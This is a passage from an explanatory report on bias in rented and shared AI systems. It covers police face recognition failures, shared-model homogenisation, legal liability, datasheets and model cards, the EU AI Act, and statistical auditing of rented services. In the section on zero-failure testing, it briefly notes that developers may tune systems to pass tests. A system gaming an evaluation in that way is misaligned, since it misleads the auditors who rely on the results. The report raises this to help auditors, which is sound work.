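The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias only about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarity. The APCC, the association of elected commissioners who oversee local forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. In March 2026 the ICO was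 still discussing the matter with the Home Office, according to its *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), and it urged all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from training data.

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator and then an investigator must review every match and find other evidence before acting. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* (Wilding and Booth) describes how these checks failed to protect Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. In January 2026 police arrested him in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, and held him for almost ten hours. The software had matched him with another man of South Asian heritage, who Choudhury said looked about ten years younger. His photograph was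 in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology. A spokesperson also said that officers had based the arrest on their own visual comparison. Both could be true, since the software picks out people who look alike, which makes it harder for officers to tell them apart. One case is not enough to show that an algorithm with equal error rates would have avoided the mistake.

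Police inspectors later found wider problems with the human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises their November report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

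#### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory repeated the test with the same photographs in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia's scores run into the thousands, so nobody could reuse the old threshold. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches.

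Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches overall returned false matches, but the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

This is a large improvement, but the perfect score comes from good photographs of 401 volunteers, only 60 of whom were Black women. Even if the software produced a false match for 5% of Black women, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no false matches among 60. The ideal range could also be narrower, or disappear, with pictures from security cameras.

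The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) describes the new algorithm as "without bias", which is more than the laboratory's results can establish. Police forces will be able to adopt it from 2027, although the Home Office had earlier expected it to be in use in 2026. The government also plans a law that would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces that break the rules.

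### When many organisations share a model

Because the country's police forces share one algorithm, a person whose photograph produces false matches can come under suspicion from any of them. The same can happen when private companies rent one service.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 20%. In both cases, a good applicant to all ten gets two wrongful rejections on average, and testing any one employer would show the same 20% error rate. But with the shared model, all ten employers reject a fifth of the good applicants, and the rest are never wrongly rejected.

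Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently:

homogenisation = P(all systems fail) ÷ [P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × ...]

If two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers, chance alone would lead both to refuse 4% of them. If both actually refuse 12%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 3. A ratio above 1 does not prove that the lenders share anything, since some borrowers may be hard for any system to judge.

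The researchers therefore compared systems with and without shared components. Training on the same data reliably made the systems fail the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger when measured for individuals than for groups such as races, so a check of group averages could miss much of it. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how the researchers adapted it to each task.

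Renting from different providers may not solve the problem either. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used the HAPI records to measure how often competing commercial services failed on the same example. These shared failures were more common than they would be if the services' errors were independent. When one service improved, it did so mostly on examples that another service already got right. A customer would have gained little by switching on the examples that every service got wrong.

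Toups and colleagues also studied skin disease diagnosis and found racial differences in the models' shared failures that did not appear among human dermatologists.

#### Why each firm may still choose the shared model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can leave employers themselves worse off even if it is more accurate than their own judgement. A small invented example shows how.

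Two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. They choose in random order, and the second firm picks from the remaining two. Each firm can rank the applicants itself, which puts the good one first 60% of the time, or rent an algorithm that does so 70% of the time. When a ranking is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

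| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival rents the algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm ranks for itself | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm rents the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better by renting the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms rent it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 44% when neither rents it. If the algorithm misjudges the good applicant, the second firm has the same faulty ranking as the first, whereas a separate ranking would have given the applicant another chance.

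The result depends on the numbers. If the algorithm were right 90% of the time and both firms rented it, each firm's chance would be 47.5%, and the good applicant would be hired more often than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument also concerns the quality of hiring, not discrimination. Still, it suggests that competition alone won't stop firms from converging on one model, even where separate judgements would serve them better.

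### Who answers in law

Courts and regulators have often held the customer responsible, even when only the provider could see the training data. Wilding recounts that in 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had broken privacy, data protection and equality law by using live face recognition. The software's supplier had kept its training data confidential. The judges thought this was commercially understandable, but held that the force still had its own duty to check the software for bias by race or sex.

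The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took a similar view of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. For years Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The commission alleged that the company never properly tested the system's accuracy, used poor photographs, and did too little to train staff or track false alarms. Employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, and false alarms were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. The supplier's contract gave no warranty of accuracy, which the commission treated as a reason why Rite Aid should have checked it. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

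A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, tests whether the provider can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's software. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that the employers make the hiring decisions.

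In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, let the main claims proceed. Lin reasoned that if employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged, the company could be their agent and so liable under discrimination law. Otherwise, employers could escape the law by delegating decisions to software. In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had argued that the applicants' experiences with different employers were too varied for a single case, but Lin found that they had enough in common because all alleged that the same system had put them at a disadvantage. The rulings decided who could sue and on what legal theory, but not whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

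## What can documenting the data do?

A customer that cannot inspect a provider's training data has to rely on what the provider writes about it. Timnit Gebru and other researchers have proposed two standard documents for this purpose. A datasheet describes a dataset and can help readers identify possible causes of bias. A model card describes a trained model and how well it works for different groups, which can reveal bias.

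### What a datasheet contains

Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, listing its operating conditions and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed doing the same for data, with a dataset's creators answering seven groups of questions. The last column of the table lists biases that honest answers could expose.

| Section | Main questions | Bias it could expose |
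|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid? | A proxy, such as billing records used to judge health |
| Composition | What is each example, and what is its label? Is the dataset a representative sample? What is missing or wrong? Which groups does it identify, and how large are they? | Under-representation, or outcomes recorded only for people whom someone selected |
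| Collection | Did someone observe the data, ask for them or infer them? When, and by what sampling method? Who did the work, and for what pay? Did the people described consent? | Records shaped by earlier decisions |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators remove, change or label? Did they keep the original data? | Label bias, or filters that remove one group's writing |
| Uses | What have people used the dataset for? Could its contents lead to unfair treatment? What should nobody use it for? | A mismatch between the data and the customer's task |
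| Distribution | Who can obtain the dataset, and under what licence? | None directly, but it shows whether outsiders can check the data |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions? | Known errors that stay in use |

Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They tested drafts of the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers moved them into the other sections.

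### A datasheet for a face dataset

Gebru and colleagues completed an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for testing whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. Researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts, released the collection in 2007. This is a shortened version of the datasheet, with conclusions a customer might draw.

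| Question | Answer | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| How many examples are there? | 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people | Most people appear only once |
| Where did they come from? | Online news stories, with names taken from captions | The people are those whom the news covers, and some names may be wrong |
| How did the creators select faces? | A face detector found them, and a person removed its false detections | Any face the detector missed is absent, and it may have missed some groups more often |
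| Which groups are in it? | 77.5% male and 22.5% female; 83.5% White, 8.5% Black and 8.0% Asian; 1.6% aged 20 or under | Children and young people are almost absent |
| How did anyone determine the groups? | Three online workers judged each picture | These are guesses from appearance |
| What is it unsuitable for? | High-stakes tasks such as law enforcement | Police should not rely on it |

Suppose a school is considering a face-matching system that a company trained on this collection. Only about 200 of the pictures show people aged 20 or under, so the school should ask for test results on children before it buys. If the company also measured accuracy on this collection, a high overall figure would not show that the system works on children, because a system that failed on every one of those pictures could still be right on 98.4% of the total.

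An employer with many Black women on its staff would learn less, because the datasheet gives sex and race separately. If sex and race were unrelated in the dataset, about 110 people in it would be Black women, but the real number could be anything from none to nearly 490. Neither customer could work out an error rate from the datasheet. Experiments with balanced face datasets have shown that a group's share of the data predicts its error rate poorly, so the shares are mainly useful for deciding which groups to test.

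The example also shows how a datasheet can fail. One question is whether anything about the dataset could lead to unfair treatment, and the answer is "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public." That answer doesn't mention that few of the people are under 20 and that most are male and white, although other sections do. The demographic figures come from a study published in 2014, seven years after the dataset's release.

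### What a model card contains

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections:

- **Model details:** who developed the model, when, which version it is, and how they trained it.
- **Intended use:** the expected tasks and users, and uses that are out of scope.
- **Factors:** what might affect performance, including groups of people, equipment such as cameras, and conditions such as lighting.
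- **Metrics:** the measures of performance, the threshold, and the uncertainty in the results.
- **Evaluation data:** the test examples and why the developer chose them.
- **Training data:** the same details if possible, or at least how the data divide between groups.
- **Quantitative analyses:** results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms, and steps taken to reduce them.
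- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything untested, such as groups missing from the evaluation data.

Disaggregated evaluation, which reports results for each group and combination of groups, is the part most likely to expose unequal errors. Mitchell and colleagues use a failed American lawsuit from 1976 to explain why combinations are needed. Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories, and the judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women.

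One of their two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of smiles among men in general. The card has no results by race or skin type because the test photographs, from CelebA, had no labels for either, and it lists this gap among the caveats. A less obvious gap is that the card does not identify the pretraining data, although bias can transfer from them. The developers had fine-tuned a model pretrained for face recognition, but the entry for training data names only CelebA.

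The other card covers a commercial classifier for toxic comments. The classifier's first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should update the card with each release. However, a model card can expose only the gaps that its writers test for, and this test used artificial sentences that named groups. It could not have revealed the bias against African American English that Sap and colleagues found in similar classifiers, because that bias depends on how people write rather than whom they mention.

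Customers need both a datasheet and a model card, because each can miss problems that the other would reveal. The American hospital software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a model card that reported the accuracy of its cost predictions by race would have looked reassuring. A datasheet that gave the label as "cost" would have let a careful buyer ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. In face recognition, a datasheet may list equal numbers from every group while the model still makes more errors on some of them, which a model card with error rates for each group would reveal.

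### What providers publish

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has its own version of the model card, called the AI Service Card. AWS (2022) introduced the cards for three products, which match faces, read identity documents and transcribe American English. Each card has four sections, on basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design choices, and advice on getting good results.

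*Amazon introduces service cards to enhance responsible AI* says the uses listed for face matching include checking a selfie against an identity document. Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out AI Service Cards for transparency on facial recognition limitations* reported in 2022 that Amazon's service card ruled out pictures too blurry or grainy for the face to be recognised. That would exclude many frames from security cameras.

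A later version, AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, covers the release that was current on 30 October 2024. In it, AWS recommends that customers test any of its AI services on their own content for each use. This is sound advice, but many customers lack the verified cases from each group that they would need to follow it.

A card is also useful only if it describes the version the customer is renting. In July 2026, AWS's card for another service, *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, still covered the November 2023 release. A customer can't tell from the date whether the service has changed since then.

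*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison for language models. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each disclosed for its main model. Twelve questions cover how the company acquired its training data, and five cover the data's properties. The table shows the share of questions in each category that a company answered adequately.

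| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of data | Risks | Acceptable use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 32% | 69% |

Most companies told customers much more about what they may do with a model than about the data it was trained on. The category covering the properties of that data had the lowest average score of any major category, and without IBM the average would have been 8%. Eight companies answered none of its five questions. Microsoft declined to take part.

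A customer could not tell even from IBM's full marks which groups are under-represented in the data, because none of the five questions is about the people who wrote the text or appear in it. The questions cover the data's size, its mix of languages and of subject areas, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether they could recreate it.

The average score for all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of earlier progress. Part of the fall must come from changes to the test, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also withdrew information they had published. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 was significantly late. Developers have since replaced most of these models,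 so the scores are better evidence of the companies' habits than of any current product.

Downloadable models are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### Whether documents change what people do

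Creators of public datasets often leave out the documentation that matters most for bias. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that they most often filled in the sections on uses and motivation. The sections on collection and processing were the least complete and frequently had no information. A customer could therefore learn what a dataset is for without learning who labelled it or what a filter removed.

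*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) looked at the same problem for model cards, and at whether software could help by nudging developers to complete them as they work. This fits the experience of Gebru and colleagues, who expect teams to write datasheets only if it is part of their normal routine.

Outside pressure can also produce disclosures. In 2024, when companies were first asked to submit reports for the Transparency Index, they published new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 questions. The following year, only 7 of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 14. These figures don't show that the disclosures led any developer to collect better data or any customer to choose a different service.

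### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this documentation compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police. The data governance rules in Article 10 resemble a datasheet and require providers of these systems to examine where their data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

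Most of that documentation goes to the authorities, not to customers. Customers, whom the Act calls deployers, receive instructions for use under Article 13. These must cover the system's purpose and accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also cover its performance on specific groups and relevant information about the training data. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control suit its purpose.

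Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which include large language models. Their providers must publish a summary of the training content and give technical information to companies that build on the models.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reports. The dates are now:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
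| Public summary of training content, and information for companies that build on the model | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Data governance, instructions and the deployer's duties, for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
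| The same duties, for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment clarified the scope of the grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when their rules begin. Under Article 111, the rules generally apply to such a system only if its design later changes significantly.

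#### Which duties reach a rented service

If an employer in Paris buys a finished product that scores recorded job interviews, the seller is the provider of a high-risk system and has the duties on data. The employer is only the deployer.

If the employer builds the tool itself from a rented language model, it becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The model's owner must publish a summary of the training data and supply technical information, but Article 10 doesn't apply to a general-purpose model as such. The employer is therefore responsible for the system's quality without having seen the model's pretraining data.

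The employer gets even less information about a rented transcription service. A model that only transcribes speech would not normally count as general-purpose, so its owner need not publish a summary. Article 25 does require suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to provide the necessary information and technical access. It is uncertain how much a small customer can obtain from a large cloud company under such an agreement. Lewicki and colleagues criticised the draft law for ignoring this imbalance of knowledge and power, and the final text only partly addresses their criticism.

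A customer can also become a provider if it sells someone else's system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The original provider normally has to help by handing over documentation, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A list of unsuitable uses can therefore protect the provider as well as warn the customer.

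A California law requires disclosures about generative AI training data in 12 categories, including the data's sources and whether the data contain personal information, according to Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*. The law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the European and Californian summaries show what is in a dataset but hide the practices, standards and reasons behind it. For example, a summary could accurately describe the C4 corpus as text from web pages without mentioning the list of banned words, which removed a larger share of the documents in African American English than of documents overall.

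### Objections and replies

#### The data are too large to describe

Nobody can read all of a modern pretraining corpus. At one minute per document, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to read a billion documents. Reading a random sample works for common features but not for small groups. African American English made up 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama, so a sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one on average. Finding 100 such documents would require reading about 1.4 million.

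Software can do some of this work, such as counting languages, websites and dates across a whole corpus. Classifiers can also estimate how much text is in a particular dialect, but these estimates can be poor, as the search for African American English in open corpora showed.

Another approach is to have a language model write the documentation. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes extracting details from what a dataset's creators have already written, such as its recommended uses, its contents and who collected it. This could save customers a lot of reading, but it can't recover facts that nobody recorded, and the documentation's sections on collection and processing are often empty.

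Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to think about their choices while there is still time to change them. That is a good reason to have people explain why they chose a label or a filter, but a much weaker reason to have them count documents by hand.

Developers can also trace provenance by recording with each document where it came from and which filters it passed through. If they also keep the rejected documents, they can calculate how much of each dialect every filter removed. This takes little work if they start when they collect the data, but may be impossible later. It would not help with old datasets copied from others whose origins are already lost.

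#### Nobody recorded the groups

A datasheet can give each group's share of the data only if someone knows who belongs to which group. Web pages seldom state their author's race, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk. Gebru and colleagues suggest using overall figures where they exist. For example, nobody has published the race or sex of each person in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, but figures are available for Enron's whole workforce.

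For test data, Mitchell and colleagues prefer groups that people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. Labelling test data this way is more practical than labelling training data, because a test needs hundreds or thousands of people instead of millions. The July amendment to the AI Act also extended the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

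#### Disclosure is commercially and legally risky

Companies treat their choice of data as a trade secret, and a list of sources can become evidence in a copyright case. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Wan and colleagues cite this litigation as a reason companies stay silent about their training data. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose its creator to legal risk.

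This objection is much stronger against naming sources than against describing the groups in the data. A speech recognition company could publish how many hours of audio it had for each accent without identifying any recordings. Mitchell and colleagues ask for roughly this when a company keeps its data secret. Publishing a model's results for each group reveals even less about where the data came from.

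IBM's full marks on training data also show that a company can disclose far more than most do, though IBM may face different legal risks from its rivals. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues did not establish why, but one possible reason is that business customers ask more questions before they buy.

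## What can auditing and repair do?

A customer that learns too little from a provider's documents can still measure how the model treats different groups. This audit needs only ordinary customer access and test cases with known answers. Repairing a bias is harder, because the customer can usually change only how it uses the model.

### Auditing a rented model

Suppose a bank lets people open accounts online by sending a selfie and a photograph of their passport, and rents a service that decides whether the two faces match. The service can mistakenly accept an impostor or reject an honest applicant. The bank decides to audit the wrongful rejections and compare applicants by sex, age and the two combined.

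It then needs test cases from its own applicants. A public collection of faces would be cheaper, but results can change from one collection to another. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) gives an example from software that converts a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. With one calibration for everyone, the software overstated this ratio for Asian faces by about 45% on one collection and understated it by about 24% on another, relative to the average for all groups.

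The bank invites a random sample of applicants to a branch, where staff check their identities. The sample has to include people the service rejected. If the bank tested only its account holders, it would miss everyone the service had wrongly turned away, and the service would look nearly perfect. Staff confirm that 2,000 people are genuine, so every rejection among them is a mistake.

| Applicants | Wrongly rejected | Rate | 95% interval |
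|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women under 60 | 8 of 800 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Men under 60 | 12 of 800 | 1.5% | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| Women 60 and over | 14 of 200 | 7.0% | 4.2% to 11.4% |
| Men 60 and over | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |

The overall rate is 1.9%. It is 2.2% for women and 1.6% for men, a difference that chance could easily explain. The problem with older women appears only when the bank looks at sex and age together.

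The intervals show which true rates are reasonably compatible with the results. A better way to compare older women with older men is to calculate an interval for the difference between their rates. The difference here is 5 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 9. The bank therefore has good evidence that the service does worse on older women, but only a rough idea of how much worse. The two groups' separate intervals overlap slightly, but this does not mean, as people often assume, that there is no real difference.

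### How many cases are enough?

A perfect score can mislead. If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent cases is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a clean result on 100 cases therefore can't rule out a true error rate of about 3%. In general, no errors in n cases leaves room for a rate of about 3 ÷ n. The bank would need about 300 clean cases from a group to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

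The test cases have to be independent. The bank learns little more from ten photographs of each of ten people than from one of each, because a service that fails on one photograph of a person will probably fail on others of the same person.

Engineers use the same reasoning to certify machines, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to models that give yes-or-no answers. It notes that developers may have adjusted their systems to pass. The bank's test would be easy to pass this way, since a service that accepted everyone would never reject an honest applicant, so the bank should also test the service with impostors.

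The more groups an auditor checks, the greater the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the service treats every group alike. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, grouped people by the first letter of their names and reported face-matching accuracy of 90% for A to F and 83% for S to Z. If the groups had been races, an auditor could easily have called that gap bias. It is more likely to come from chance, or from a few people with many photographs, than from the letters themselves.

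Ferrara proposes a method that adapts to the size of each group. It uses a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian calculation, which handles scarce data better, for small ones. The method also gives the smallest gap that the data could reveal. If a group is so small that the test could detect only an enormous gap, the auditor can report that the result is inconclusive, not that the service is fair.

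The bank should repeat the test after every update, preferably on the same cases. Suppose a new version changes the answer for 20 of the 2,000 applicants, accepting 5 whom the old version rejected and rejecting 15 whom the old version accepted. The error rate rises only from 1.9% to 2.4%. But if the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time. Comparing answers case by case can reveal a decline that is easy to miss when comparing only the two error rates.

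### Why the choice of measure matters

A system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, and sometimes no adjustment can make it fair on both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation that links four quantities:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that is truly positive. Precision is the share of people marked positive who are truly positive. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of truly positive people whom the system misses.

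Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend, with a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool correctly flags 350 of them. At a precision of 0.7, those 350 are 70% of everyone it flagged, so it flagged 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is those 150 divided by the 500 people who did not reoffend, or 30%.

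In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The tool correctly flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 13%. Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the tool is equally precise and misses the same share of reoffenders in both.

A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but then the precision or the false negative rates would have to differ. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, or in special cases such as a tool that never makes mistakes.

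#### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica matched the scores with criminal records from the following two years and counted every score above 4 as higher risk.

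| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both used correct figures but reached opposite conclusions about COMPAS. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that it was fair because its precision was similar for both groups, so a high score meant much the same for each.

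Chouldechova's equation implies that if COMPAS's precision and false negative rate had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%. The difference in base rates alone would therefore have produced most of the gap between the actual false positive rates, which were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

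Equalising the error rates would have moved the difference to precision. If both groups had had the overall false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37%, precision would have been about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. A judge would then have had to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

The equation uses the recorded base rates, but ProPublica counted someone as reoffending only if a new offence led to a jail booking. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference in base rates comes from policing, and equal precision means only that the tool predicts arrests equally well for both groups. This is label bias, and choosing among the four quantities will not correct it.

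*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset also included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the precision but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who didn't reoffend and the false negative rate only among those who did, so neither depends on the proportion of reoffenders. The racial gap in these error rates therefore remains after the correction.

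#### Measures for face recognition

Auditors can disagree even about a single kind of error. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared ways of ranking five face recognition algorithms. These are two of them, tested on Asian faces:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed matches, women | 35.0% | 10.0% |
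| Missed matches, men | 20.2% | 3.2% |
| Difference | 14.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Cases per group needed to detect the gap | 154 | 214 |

Algorithm 5 has the smallest difference between the sexes of the five algorithms, and algorithm 1 has the largest. But algorithm 1 is the fairest by the ratio, and algorithm 5 is fourth. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest a third measure, the number of test cases needed to detect the gap, reasoning that a bias is small if it takes a lot of evidence to find. This measure ranks algorithm 5 first and algorithm 1 second.

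Algorithm 5 is better for a woman who has to use one of them, since it fails her 10% of the time instead of 35%. A ratio of error rates can make an accurate system look bad because dividing by a very small rate gives a large number. But when errors are rare, the difference between the rates can make a serious problem look trivial. False match rates of 0.001% and 0.1% differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, although one group is falsely matched 100 times as often.

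The international standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC 19795-10, calls for differences and ratios in error rates by group but doesn't prescribe a single measure of fairness, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). It recommends one threshold for everyone, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). That paper also reports results with a separate threshold for each group, for comparison with older research, but warns that these results look too favourable and discourages others from using them. *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, by Fime, a company that tests such products, summarises a comparison of 19 measures and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias.

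A customer can avoid much of this dispute by asking for each group's error rates, from which it can calculate any of these measures. It still has to decide which errors matter most. In the bank's case, a wrongly rejected applicant has to visit a branch, while an impostor's victim may lose money.

### What an audit can show about the cause

An output test shows whom a service fails and how often, but several causes can produce the same errors. Older women may be rare in the training data, or the women in the bank's sample may have had older passport photographs. The bank can check the second possibility by comparing people whose passports are equally recent. If the gap disappears, the age of the photographs is probably the cause, and the bank can ask for a newer picture.

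An audit can also look for the inputs that a model relies on. A hiring model might lower one group's scores for job history and raise them for education, so that both groups get the same average score. Ferrara describes a test for this. It first calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, and a second model then predicts people's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently even though the outcomes look equal. A customer can estimate the contributions by sending many slightly altered versions of each case, though the provider may charge for every one.

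Inspecting the training data can reveal possible causes of bias that no test of a model's outputs would, such as the list of banned words that removed so much African American English from the C4 corpus. But inspecting the data does not measure what any model learned from it.

Outsiders can inspect only public data. MS-Celeb-1M, a public collection of celebrity faces, has about ten million pictures of 100,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. From a random sample of 1,000 of those people, inspectors could estimate any group's share to within about three percentage points, provided they could tell who belonged to the group. Meta and Google have trained models on collections that may exceed 100 million pictures uploaded by their users, which outsiders cannot sample.

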